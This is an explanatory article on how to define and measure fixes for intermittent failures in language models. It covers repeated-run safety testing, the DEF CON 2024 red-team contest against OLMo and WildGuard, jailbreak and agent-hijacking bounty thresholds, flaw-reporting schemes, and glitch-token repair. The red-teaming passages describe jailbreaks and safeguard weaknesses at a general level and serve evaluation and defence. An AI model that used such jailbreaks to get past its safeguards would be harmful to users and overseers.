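# What counts as fixing a failure in a stochastic language model

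## Why the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time

Fixing a fault in ordinary software means changing the program so that the fault no longer occurs. This definition is harder to apply to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because chance plays a part in every text they produce. The same prompt (the question or instruction a user types) can lead to a bad answer on one run and a good answer on the next, even though the model hasn't changed. "Fixed" can therefore mean at least three things: the prompt in the original report no longer triggers the failure, the failure now happens less often than some chosen rate, or rewordings of the prompt no longer trigger it either. The same failure can count as fixed under one of these definitions but not under another.

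### How a model picks its words

A language model writes one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the pick as a weighted random choice, with a setting called temperature controlling the weights.

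The software divides each token's score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities, so a low temperature widens the gaps between likely and unlikely tokens and a high temperature narrows them. Suppose that at temperature 1, the first word of a model's reply to a harmful request begins a refusal 90% of the time and a compliant answer 10% of the time, which gives odds of 9 to 1. At temperature 0.5, the odds become 81 to 1, and the compliant opening appears in about 1.2% of runs. At temperature 2, the odds become 3 to 1, and it appears in 25% of runs.

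One token sampled early can greatly change the rest of a reply, because every later token depends on the ones before it. A reply that opens with "Sure" tends to continue quite differently from one that opens with "I can't". *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), a philosophical paper, uses this path-dependence to explain why a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question.

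### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token instead of sampling at random, so the same prompt should in theory produce the same text. Models hosted online often produce different text anyway.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from an AI company, gives the most careful explanation of why a model's token scores can vary slightly between runs of the same prompt. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which a chip adds them can slightly change the result. A server handles many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects how the chip splits up its sums. That size depends on how many other people are sending requests at that moment, which the user can't control. When two tokens are nearly tied for the top score, the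 resulting small differences can change which one ranks first.

Thinking Machines tested this by running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, a large model that anyone can download. The runs produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company rewrote the low-level code so that batch size no longer affected the sums, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new code was slower. In a speed test on a smaller model, its best version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard code.

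This variation matters more when the model has no strong preference for the next token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several chips, batch sizes and models, and found that the shifts were negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

Different wording doesn't necessarily mean a different outcome, since a correct answer can be phrased in more than one way. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured exact repeats at temperature zero and found distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini and about 9% for llama3.1-8b, but some of those outputs may differ only in phrasing. Average success can also stay steady while results on individual items change. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), three runs of GPT-5 on the same task, writing test cases for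 software specifications, each succeeded close to 96% of the time, yet the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements.

Many current models do not offer temperature zero. According to Anthropic's *migration guide* for developers, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject any non-default temperature, and temperature zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier ones. Google Cloud's *content generation parameters* page also notes that some variation is possible at temperature zero. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested this by sending that model the same problem twice with temperature set to zero. Both runs reached the same correct answer, but the derivations differed token by token and the amount of reasoning differed by about 13%.

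### Putting numbers on a failure

Since one run tells us little, it helps to describe a failure by how often it happens. Here a *failure* is an output that breaks a stated expectation of the model's behaviour, as judged by a stated scorer, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. The *per-prompt failure probability*, p, is the chance that one run of a given prompt produces the failure. The *failure rate*, r, is the average of p over a stated set or distribution of prompts. The *scope* is that set or distribution, together with the settings under which the model runs. The definition of a failure and any claim to have fixed it apply within that scope.

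The scope should include the settings because p changes with them, and outsiders do not always know what they are. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) sent 200 identical requests to each of several hosted models on 1 September 2026 without setting a temperature. The providers do not disclose their defaults, so the paper had to record them as unknown.

A single prompt's failure probability, p, can differ greatly from the failure rate across a scope of prompts, r. Suppose a scope contains ten prompts that ask for medical dosage advice in different ways, and a wrong dose counts as a failure. The prompt that a user reported has p = 0.40, two others have p = 0.05, and the remaining seven never fail. The failure rate r is (0.40 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 10 = 5%. A tester who runs each of the ten prompts once has a 54% chance of seeing no failure. A tester who runs only the reported prompt,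 once, has a 60% chance of seeing a good answer and could then conclude that nothing is wrong.

The *time-to-fix* is the time from the first report of a failure to when a stated definition of "fixed" is met. Suppose the user reports the wrong dose on 1 March. On 11 March the company changes the model, and p for the reported prompt drops from 0.40 to 0.04 while the other nine prompts stay as they were. The failure rate falls to 1.4%. If "fixed" means one clean rerun of the reported prompt, the company will very probably record a fix on 11 March, ten days after the report. It could also have recorded one on 2 March, before changing the model, by rerunning the prompt and happening to get a correct answer. If "fixed" means a failure rate below 1%, the failure is still open.

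### Two experiments with repeated runs

Broadwater (2026) measured how misleading a few runs of a prompt can be. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* adapts a method from electronics, in which engineers heat and shake components to bring out faults early. Broadwater's version runs the same prompt many times at several sampling temperatures and counts the failures.

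Broadwater tested four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. The 90 prompts came from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark that sorts risky requests into categories taken from regulations and company policies, with five prompts from each of 18 categories. The first test ran each prompt three times at temperature zero to imitate normal benchmark practice. The second ran each prompt 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Another model, gpt-4o-mini, judged every answer. Anything other than a safe and coherent reply counted as a failure, including gibberish and answers that sidestepped a harmful request without plainly refusing it.

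| Temperature zero, same 90 prompts | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score, 3 runs per prompt (1 is perfect) | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| Failure rate, 100 runs per prompt | 7.8% | 19.5% |
| Failure rate, counting only harmful answers | 1.3% | 5.4% |

Over 100 runs, Gemma fails two and a half times as often as the other model, though the two look almost the same on the short test. At those rates, Gemma would fail roughly 19,500 of every 100,000 such requests and the other model roughly 7,800.

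The contrast is real but somewhat overstated. The benchmark score gives half credit for an answer that sidesteps without refusing, while the failure rate counts it as a full failure, and most of Gemma's failures were of that kind. With half credit, Broadwater's counts over 100 runs would give Gemma a score of about 0.88 and GPT-OSS about 0.92. These scores still differ from the short-test scores. The number of runs is a poor explanation for the gap, because running each prompt more times does not push an average over 90 prompts in one direction. Some other difference between the two procedures must explain it.

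One run can only estimate a prompt's failure probability as 0 or 1, and three runs are still too few to characterise a single prompt. A prompt with a failure probability of 0.10 gets through three runs without a failure 73% of the time. For every model in the February experiment, the share of prompts with no observed failure was lower over repeated runs than over three, as expected when each prompt has more chances to fail.

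The second paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), appeared in April. It is not an independent replication, because it has the same author, method and four models as the first. It also reports the same figures from a preliminary study of Gemma, whose failure rate was about 5.5% at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. The sampling depths match too, though this paper gives the number of prompts as about 225.

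On average, 14.4% of answers failed in the three-run test. But 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure in three runs, and a small group of prompts accounted for most of the failures, some of them failing all three times. For most prompts, the estimate of p stabilized only after 20 to 50 runs, and showing that a rate is very low takes far more. Three runs estimated the average failure rate fairly well but were a poor guide to which prompts were safe, which matters to someone checking a reported failure on one particular prompt.

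The two papers differ on how temperature affects failures. In April, Broadwater wrote that repeated sampling amplifies temperature's effect. The February comparison across models found that failure rates stayed roughly stable between temperatures 0 and 0.8 for three of the four models, while GPT-OSS's fell from about 8% to about 3%. Lower temperature is therefore not reliably safer, and testing a fix only at temperature zero may give a misleading picture of what users see.

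Broadwater treats runs as independent but concedes that shared servers could make them resemble one another, which would make the estimates less certain than they look. The check on the judging model was a manual review of only 100 answers. The models tested were small or, in GPT-4o's case, ageing, so the percentages do not carry over to the strongest systems of late 2026. Cost is no obstacle to repeating the exercise on newer models. Broadwater estimates that 225 prompts cost about $0.06 per model at three runs each and $0.95 at fifty.

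### The contrast with an ordinary software bug

Most software is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. If a spreadsheet program crashes whenever someone types a date before 1900, a developer can follow the reported steps, see the crash, change the code, and follow the steps again. One run before the change and one after are enough to show that the crash is fixed. Some bugs do come and go, usually because they depend on the timing of several processes, and programmers dread them because they can't be checked this way.

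Intermittent failures are normal in language models. A developer who cannot reproduce a reported failure therefore cannot conclude that the report was wrong, and one good answer after a change does not show that the change worked. Deterministic serving, like the kind Thinking Machines built, would help with part of this, because each prompt would then either always fail or always succeed at temperature zero. It would not help the many users whose answers are sampled randomly, and developers still would not know what happens when someone changes a word in the prompt.

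The date matters because people use fix times to judge whether mistakes with AI can still be corrected. If developers keep closing reported failures within days as models become more capable, releasing a system and repairing what goes wrong looks workable. If fix times lengthen or failures stay open, that approach looks much less safe. Both conclusions depend on what had to be true for someone to mark a failure "fixed". In the dosage example, the failure would be recorded as fixed in ten days even though the prompt still produces a wrong dose four times in a hundred.

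## What the failure is: one answer, one prompt or a pattern

Whether a failure is fixed depends on what counts as the failure. In the dosage example, the user received one wrong answer, but the same prompt often fails and two similar prompts sometimes do. The user's report could therefore be about the answer, the prompt, or a pattern of failures across many prompts with something in common.

A developer cannot fix a bad answer that a user has already read. The developer can send a correction and make another such answer less likely, but that likelihood is a property of a prompt or a group of prompts. Calling a single bad answer "fixed" is therefore a claim about how likely that prompt or group is to produce another one.

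A failure on one prompt is easier to handle because the developer can run the prompt repeatedly before and after a change and see whether p, the probability of failure, has fallen. But the result covers only that wording, and users rarely phrase the same question in exactly the same way.

Fixing a pattern means lowering the failure rate r over a scope, and someone has to decide which prompts the scope includes. The ten dosage prompts have a failure rate of 5%. If the scope is widened to 1,000 medical prompts and the other 990 never fail, the rate becomes 0.05%. A developer who had promised a rate below 0.1% could then declare the failure fixed without changing the model.

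### The DEF CON exercise of 2024

In 2023, AI Village, a group that hosts AI events at the DEF CON hacking convention in Las Vegas, ran a contest in which players hunted for single examples of chatbots behaving badly. Its August 2024 contest, Generative Red Team 2, asked for datasets instead. AI Village argued that no model is right every time, so a company can dismiss any one example as a fluke. Participants had to show that the model tended to fail.

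The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, combined with WildGuard, a second model that screens out harmful requests. A panel of staff from the institute and from UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, acted as the company receiving the reports. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the panel's side. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports, and the panel paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

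To succeed, a report had to show that OLMo violated its model card, the public document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. In *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards*, McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024) explained that giving each weakness its own report, the usual practice in computer security, would not work. A model that refuses 99% of the prompts that would draw out toxic text will still produce billions of toxic replies if enough people use it. Its operator might have to report billions of prompts separately even if they shared one cause. The organisers therefore asked for "flaws", which they defined as unexpected behaviour outside the model's documented intent and scope. Model cards at the time mostly listed benchmark scores and contained little about intent, so the panel wrote a new card with claims it knew were too ambitious.

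Some of those claims were statistical. According to *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a prize-winner's account published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the card stated that OLMo would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One toxic reply doesn't contradict that claim, which allows for up to one in twenty, but a refusal rate of 80% over several hundred such questions would contradict it.

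AI Village's *Rubric* graded reports highest when they described a violation serious enough to change the card or the model, covered behaviour that published tests had missed, and used a soundly built dataset. Reporters who disputed an existing test result had to meet a higher standard of proof.

### Why the panel sent most reports back

Most reports failed the first stage of review. McGregor and colleagues write that the most common problem was that a report demonstrated one more case of a known type of failure without showing anything systematic. A single failing prompt might be a sign of a wider problem, or the reporter might have tried many prompts and kept the one that produced the failure.

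AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* gives the example of a system that behaves properly 99% of the time. A tester needs 100 attempts on average to get a failure, and someone who makes exactly 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one. With 495 people trying, many single failures were certain to occur even if the model met every claim on its model card.

Participants found this frustrating, and after half a day of judging the panel changed the payments. A report that showed where the card needed to change would earn $500, ten times the earlier amount. A single valid prompt would earn $50, and the panel would encourage the participant to build it into something broader. The panel judged all the existing reports again and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model past its safeguards. Participants could mass-produce these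 and collect $50 for each, so the panel then dropped them from the lower tier.

The small payments still seem to have been useful. One security engineer began with single jailbreaks, objected when the panel rejected them, and eventually produced systematic demonstrations that brought his total winnings to $2,350. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 awards. They recommend that companies build their reporting around systematic flaws but keep a limited reward for single prompts.

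The contest software also logged every prompt and every output. Suppose a reporter submits 20 bad answers to one prompt. The prompt fails 80% of the time if they came from 25 runs, but 1% of the time if they came from 2,000. The panel could see the number of runs in the log, so nobody could hide the successful ones. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data.

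Ordinary users who send a company a screenshot provide no log, and even a log doesn't settle which prompts belong to the pattern. A participant could try 200 unrelated prompts, pick the 20 that fail most and present them as a category. To guard against this, the reporter needs to describe the category independently of the results, for example as "questions about laws that do not exist", and count every prompt that fits the description. A retest after a repair also needs to cover the whole category, because retesting only the prompts that failed before can make the change look better than it is.

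### A flaw that the panel resolved on paper

The prize for best single submission went to a report in the category "Questions about laws that do not exist". The winner, writing for CSET, had asked OLMo to summarise invented legislation, including a Nevada bill on AI and food sanitation. OLMo did so and supplied a bill number. The participant submitted eight such prompts, with statistics showing that they often produced the failure. The panel replied that the report was close to the top tier but needed 20 different prompts.

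The eight prompts already had convincing failure probabilities, so running them more often would not have helped. The panel asked for 20 prompts because it wanted evidence that the failure extended beyond those eight. Twenty looks like a rule of thumb, and a reporter could still choose 20 prompts that closely resemble each other. Still, the request brought the evidence closer to showing a pattern, and the participant won after adding 12 more prompts.

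The panel responded by adding a warning to the model card that the model might accidentally give professional advice and was no replacement for a qualified professional. OLMo itself stayed the same, so the Nevada prompt was as likely as before to produce a fictional law. The rules allowed this. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* describes the panel's job as deciding whether to patch a flaw, disclose it in the documentation, or both, and a documentation change was enough to earn the bounty.

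If a failure is an output that breaks a stated expectation, a developer can remove the failure by changing the expectation. This is sometimes reasonable, because a warning helps people who read it. McGregor and colleagues say that the new text substantially reduces the chance that responsible users will repeat the harm, but they don't measure that reduction, which depends on lawyers reading model cards. A record of fix times should at least separate repairs to the model from changes to its documentation.

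Another discovery at the event shows the value of looking for patterns. The panel found that the link between WildGuard and OLMo had a more permissive setting than intended. When the filter flagged a request, the system prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of automatically inserting a refusal. Many of the reports reflected this setting. A developer could have patched the failures in those reports one prompt at a time without changing the setting.

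### Which failures companies accept

OpenAI excluded model safety problems from its security bug bounty because, it said, they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It directed reports of these problems to a separate form and also excluded invented answers from the bounty. SecurityWeek reported that Google made a similar choice for its AI reward programme in October 2025, though Google still encouraged researchers to report those problems by other routes.

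When OpenAI pays for reports of failures that occur only some of the time, its rules specify how often or how widely the failures must occur. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) began accepting reports of text that hijacks an AI agent, a system that takes actions on a user's behalf, if the attack works at least 50% of the time. That rule sets a minimum p for a single attack. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) required one prompt to get past the safeguards on all ten test questions.

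These rules are for deciding which reports to pay for, and they would make poor definitions of "fixed". If a repair cut a hijacking attack's success rate from 60% to 40%, a new report of the same attack would no longer qualify for payment, even though the attack would still often work.

### The FLARE-AI definitions

The DEF CON panel judged one model against a model card written for the purpose. Most people who find a failure have no such panel or card. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common reporting system for any AI product, and begins by defining four terms that different professions use in overlapping ways.

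| Term | Definition in FLARE-AI, condensed |
|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system |
| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident (a safety engineer's term) |
| Vulnerability | Conditions that may lead to an incident (a security professional's term, used for software threats) |
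| Incident | A real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations |

An incident is an event, so it refers to a particular answer and its consequences. The other terms describe conditions, which may consist of one prompt or a pattern. "Flaw" is much broader here than it was at DEF CON, because an implicit policy is enough and the definition sets no minimum frequency. A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in a thousand runs would qualify. This is sensible for a system that collects reports, since a stricter definition would turn away people who had seen a real problem only once. But whoever receives the report has to decide what would count as fixing the flaw.

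Existing forms help little with that decision. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 of them, from AI companies, security agencies and incident databases, and found that they had between 7 and 53 fields. Most asked for the model's name but had no standard field for its version or for how the user reached it, such as through a website or another company's product. Without those details, a developer may retest the wrong system.

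The appendices list the kinds of information the survey looked for. They include instructions for reliably replicating the issue, steps taken to reduce the risk, and "prevalence", which covers both how widespread a problem is and how often it occurs. Because prevalence combines the two, it is hard to distinguish a single prompt that fails 90% of the time from a broad category of prompts that fails 1% of the time. The list has no entry for the number of runs, the number of failures or the date of a fix.

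Reproduction steps and statistical validation are optional in FLARE-AI's report format. The sample report in the appendices rates its flaw's prevalence as "uncommon" and gives no number. The design includes status labels (exploited, investigating, remediated) to match a format used by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and lets recipients send status updates to reporters. The design doesn't specify whether a prompt counts as remediated when its failure probability has dropped from 40% to 4%. Longpre and colleagues note in the appendices that models have no clear boundary between exploited and unexploited states, and that outsiders may be unable to reproduce an issue after a company has repaired it.

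FLARE-AI also stores no reports centrally by default, so any record of when a failure was closed would stay with the organisations that received the report. When the system launched in July 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described it as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

### The lawyer and the invented citation

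Lawyers have repeatedly submitted court documents citing cases that a chatbot made up. McGregor and colleagues discuss two examples from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. One example involves ChatGPT and the other Google's Bard. They ask whether such harms are the expected result of a known failure rate or a sign of a deeper problem.

Suppose a developer publishes a measurement showing that 2% of its model's answers to legal questions contain an invented citation. A lawyer then receives such an answer and files it. This is clearly an incident under the FLARE-AI definitions, but it is harder to say whether there is anything to fix.

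One view is that this was not a failure. The model did what its documentation said it would, so the event was neither unexpected nor outside the stated scope, and under the DEF CON definition it reveals no flaw. The developer learns nothing new from the report. If every such report counted as a new failure, the list of failures would grow with the number of users even if the model never changed, and the developer could never close it. On this view, the lawyer should have checked the citation, and the developer was responsible for publishing the error rate.

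An average failure rate can hide a pattern. Suppose 2% of legal questions mention a law or case that doesn't exist, and the model invents details in 90% of its answers to those questions but in only 0.2% of its answers to the rest. The overall rate is about 2%, but about 90% of the answers with invented details come from that small group of questions. The OLMo submission makes such a group plausible, since prompts about fictional laws produced false answers with high probability.

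A developer can easily check this by running the lawyer's prompt 20 more times. A prompt that fails 2% of the time will most likely produce no failures, while one that fails 90% of the time will produce about 18. If about 18 runs fail, the published figure was badly misleading for this lawyer, and the developer can then test similar questions to see how far the problem extends.

If the prompt does fail about 2% of the time, people who answer "no" are right that the report contains no news, but that doesn't make 2% acceptable. A developer who publishes a failure rate has described the model's behaviour, and a court is entitled to expect better from a legal research tool. The developer could lower the rate, add software that checks each citation against a database of real cases, or tell lawyers not to use the model. No one can say when the failure is fixed until the developer has chosen one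 of these.

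## Fixed when the reported prompt no longer triggers it

The simplest way to decide whether a developer has fixed a failure is to run the reported prompt again. A *reported-prompt fix* means that n reruns of that exact prompt, with stated settings and a stated scorer, produce no failure. The definition includes n, which is 1 when someone retries the prompt once and reports that it now works.

"That exact prompt" means everything that reached the model. Earlier messages in the conversation, uploaded files and the company's hidden instructions can all change p, the chance of a failure. A developer who copies only the last line from a user's screenshot may be testing a prompt that never failed.

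### How often an unchanged prompt passes anyway

If a prompt fails with probability p, n independent runs all give good answers with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A prompt that fails 5% of the time passes one rerun 95% of the time and 20 reruns in a row 36% of the time, even if the model hasn't changed.

| Failure probability, p | Passes 1 rerun | Passes 5 | Passes 20 | Passes 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
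| 1% | 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 1.2% | almost never |
| 40% | 60% | 8% | 0.004% | almost never |

The right n therefore depends on p, how often the prompt failed before the change. To have at most a 5% chance of calling the prompt fixed when its failure rate hasn't changed, a developer needs 6 reruns if p was 40%, 59 if it was 5%, and 299 if it was 1%. To estimate p, the developer has to run the prompt many times on the old model first, which few people would think to do after already seeing it fail.

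The reported prompt can also pass while p is still above zero. In the dosage example, the company's change lowered p from 40% to 4%. The prompt would then have a 44% chance of passing all 20 reruns, which the company would record as a fix.

A developer can also get a pass by repeating the test often enough. Suppose a team reruns a prompt 20 times every Monday and closes the report after the first clean batch. If p stays at 5%, the team has an 89% chance of closing the report within five weeks without repairing anything. The team could prevent this by setting the number of reruns in advance and testing only after a change expected to help.

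### Why most failures seem to vanish on a rerun

The problem is worse for a list of failures, because it contains only prompts that have already failed. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 prompts once each, of which 900 fail 1% of the time and 100 fail 20% of the time. The tester should expect about 29 failures, 9 from the first group and 20 from the second. If the tester reruns those 29 prompts once on the same model, only about 4 should fail again. The other 25, or 86% of the list, would appear fixed.

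The results differ only by chance. Most of the 29 prompts usually get good answers and happened to get a bad one on the first run. This is regression to the mean, in which cases picked for an extreme result tend to have more ordinary results the next time.

This makes it hard to tell a good repair from a useless one. On one rerun, 86% of the listed failures disappear after a change that does nothing, and 93% disappear after a change that halves every prompt's failure probability. A company could truthfully announce that "93% of reported failures no longer occur", but readers would learn very little from that figure.

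The list also omits about 80 of the 100 prompts that fail 20% of the time, because they passed the first run. Even if the developer fixed all 29 listed prompts so that they never failed again, the failure rate over the full 1,000 would only fall from 2.9% to 2.5%.

More reruns help, but slowly. With five reruns of each listed prompt, 52% of the prompts still pass on an unchanged model. With 20 reruns, 26% still pass, and nearly all of those are prompts that fail 1% of the time.

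A better remedy is to rerun the list on the old model as well. With 20 runs per prompt, the old model should produce about 82 failures across the 29 prompts. A model with every failure probability halved should produce about 41, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. This requires access to the old model, which the developer usually has but the person who reported the failure usually doesn't.

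Some testers might confirm each failure before adding it to the list. If they rerun every failing prompt once and drop those that pass, the list shrinks to about 4 prompts, nearly all of them frequent failures, and they lose 16 prompts that fail one time in five. If they instead rerun each prompt five times and keep any that fails again at least once, they would keep about 13 of the 20.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) addresses prompts that look clean after a few runs but fail when sampled more. The procedure runs each prompt five times, uses the results and features such as the prompt's similarity to other prompts to predict which prompts have undetected failures, and then checks those predictions with more runs. A prompt with a 5% failure rate would pass all five initial runs 77% of the time.

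The automatic judge in the same paper agreed with human reviewers on 80.0% of responses. Of the answers it marked as failures, 81.1% really were failures. The rest were good answers, and rerunning their prompts would tend to produce a pass because nothing was wrong. The judge also caught only 76.0% of the failures that people identified. Extra reruns make up for those misses only if the judge's mistakes are random. A judge that consistently misclassifies one kind of bad answer will pass it 20 times in a row, so a person should read at least some of the answers it passed before anyone closes the report.

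### Google's summaries of liver tests

In January 2026, Google applied something like this definition to AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear above its ordinary search results and that millions of people use. At the start of the month, The Guardian reported that several of these summaries gave misleading health information. According to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*, the summary for the search "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" took no account of a patient's nationality, sex, ethnicity or age, and experts warned that seriously ill people might think their results were normal and skip follow-up appointments.

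The Guardian then found that Google had stopped showing a summary for that search and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". Slightly different searches, such as "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test), still produced one. Google told reporters it was reviewing these new examples.

The reworded searches may not have kept their summaries for long. Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls AI summaries for liver test queries amid accuracy concerns* says that TechCrunch tried several of the same searches on 11 January, hours after The Guardian's article, and saw no summaries. iAfrica's *Google Pulls Some AI Overviews After Report Flags Misleading Health Information* says that the reworded searches were among those that showed no summary. Google still offered to answer the question in AI Mode, a separate AI search feature. On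 the Tuesday after the article, Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) found that the two original searches still showed no summary.

One search without a summary is weak evidence that the summary was removed, because the same search might produce one next time. Chance is unlikely to explain the results for the two reported searches, since three news organisations found no summaries over about two days. The evidence on the reworded searches is weaker and comes mostly from TechCrunch's check, although a company already reviewing those searches might well have turned off their summaries too.

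Under the reported-prompt definition, Google had a fix within eleven days of The Guardian's first article. The British Liver Trust (2026), a charity that says it identified the problem in early 2025, welcomed the change but warned that someone who asked the question differently might still get a misleading summary. Its director of communications, Vanessa Hebditch, called the exercise "nit-picking a single search result" that Google could simply switch off, in remarks to The Guardian that iAfrica reprinted. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, which describes a 2023 attack on the model, similarly argues that patching an exploit is not the same as fixing the underlying vulnerability.

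It isn't clear what Google changed. The company declined to discuss individual removals, saying only that it works on "broad improvements" and acts under its policies where appropriate. The British Liver Trust described the summaries as "adjusted", but reporters who ran the two searches found no summary. If Google only switched off the summary, the model behind it may be as likely as before to give the same ranges when someone asks another way. This was still a sensible first step, because a reader in a hurry is better off with no summary than with a dangerous one.

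Google also never agreed that the answers were wrong. It said its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate". TechSpot reported that several other summaries criticised by The Guardian, including some on cancer and mental health, stayed up. Google said it kept them because they linked to reputable sources and told people when to seek expert advice. The Guardian and the charities were judging the answers by a different standard from Google's, so rerunning the prompts could not settle whether the answers were failures.

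### Why people use it anyway

Despite these problems, the definition has advantages that the alternatives lack, including its very low cost. At the prices Broadwater reported for the repeated-run experiments, fifty runs of one prompt cost less than half a cent, which even a customer or a small company with no testing department can afford.

The reporter can also check the result without the company's help. In the liver case, Google would not say what it had done, but anyone could repeat the searches. If Google had claimed that misleading summaries now appeared in fewer than 1% of medical searches, outsiders would have needed Google's list of searches and a panel of doctors to test the claim.

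A rerun is also much more informative when the prompt fails than when it passes. If a company says a prompt can no longer produce a wrong dose, one wrong dose disproves the claim. The reported prompt is therefore worth rerunning whatever other definition of a fix a developer uses. A developer who claims a low overall failure rate will have trouble persuading the person who reported the prompt if it still fails 40% of the time.

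### Failures that belong to an exact string

Some failures depend on a particular string of characters, and for these, rerunning the original test makes more sense. A glitch token is an entry in a model's vocabulary that the model handles abnormally. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "fortawesome". The model correctly described an icon library when the name was written "fort awesome", but described a game about building forts when it was written without the space. A test for this failure has to use the string without the space, because adding the space makes the failure disappear.

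To find such tokens, Tang and colleagues asked ten models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. They labelled a token faulty if the model got any of the three wrong. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of the tokens in each vocabulary were faulty. They ran the tests at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, which they say made the results fully reproducible. If so, one rerun in their setup is enough to check a repair, because an unrepaired token can't pass by luck.

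Their first experiment shows how retesting only the original failures can hide new ones. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, builds tokens by joining shorter pieces according to a list of merge rules. The obvious repair is to delete the rule that produces a faulty token, so that the model receives the shorter pieces instead. On Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, this repaired 40.73% of the 29,451 faulty tokens, or about 12,000. But it also broke about 14,200 tokens that had worked before, leaving the model with more failures than it started with, because longer words needed the same rules. For example, deleting the rule for "rastructure" split "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model then failed the tests on it.

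GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer and the model alone and changes only what passes between them. When a known faulty token appears, the software swaps it for a sequence of normal tokens that spell the same text. Tang and colleagues build the table of swaps in advance, as follows:

1. For each faulty token, list the ways to spell the same text with normal tokens, and use a cheap score to pick up to eight candidates.
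2. Drop any candidate that fails one of three check prompts.
3. Score the rest on twelve more prompts, with a penalty for breaking something that worked, and choose the best.
4. Test the winner on four further prompts. If it fails any of them, keep the original token and don't try the runner-up.

The last rule prevents the software from trying candidates until one passes the four prompts. Otherwise, some candidates would pass because they happened to suit those prompts, a problem similar to that of the team that reruns a prompt every Monday until it passes.

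The final test reran the three tasks that had identified the faulty tokens. The exact wording of these tasks had not been used to choose the swaps. Across the ten models, an average of 85.10% of faulty tokens passed, with a range from 80.50% to 91.04%. The strongest rival method, which adds a small trained component to the model, averaged 70.73%. GlitchPatch broke none of the normal tokens because it doesn't change text that contains no faulty token.

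On Qwen3.8-27B, 89.2% of faulty tokens got a swap that passed both the check prompts and the last four prompts, but only 87.50% of faulty tokens passed the separate final test. About 500 tokens therefore looked repaired until they were tested with wording that the selection process hadn't used. Tang and colleagues chose their settings on this model, so its result may be slightly too high, but they got similar results with the same settings on the other nine models.

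The repair helped less when the tokens appeared in ordinary tasks. Tang and colleagues tested five of the models on 2,000 faulty tokens each, asking them to answer questions about the thing named, copy text exactly, and complete names in computer code. Average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%, so the repair removed about 41% of the errors, much less than the 85% fix rate might suggest. Some of the remaining errors may have nothing to do with glitch tokens, because the models presumably make mistakes with ordinary words too, but the paper's summary of these results has no comparison figure for ordinary words.

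A table of swaps also works for only one tokenizer and one version of the model, so the developer has to rebuild it after any retraining. For the models in the paper, building the table took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours on eight high-end chips. If the developer forgets to rebuild it, the next release could again treat "fortawesome" as a fort-building game, and a user who kept the original prompt could discover this by running it once or twice.

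## Fixed when the failure rate is below a threshold

Glitch tokens are unusual because they fail on one exact string. Most failures occur across many prompts and only some of the time, so a developer needs a definition of "fixed" that covers a set of prompts and tolerates an occasional bad answer. A *threshold fix* means that the failure rate r over a stated scope is below a chosen number t. For example, a company might promise that fewer than 1% of its model's answers to questions about medicine doses give a wrong dose. How low t should be depends on how many people use the model and how much harm each failure does.

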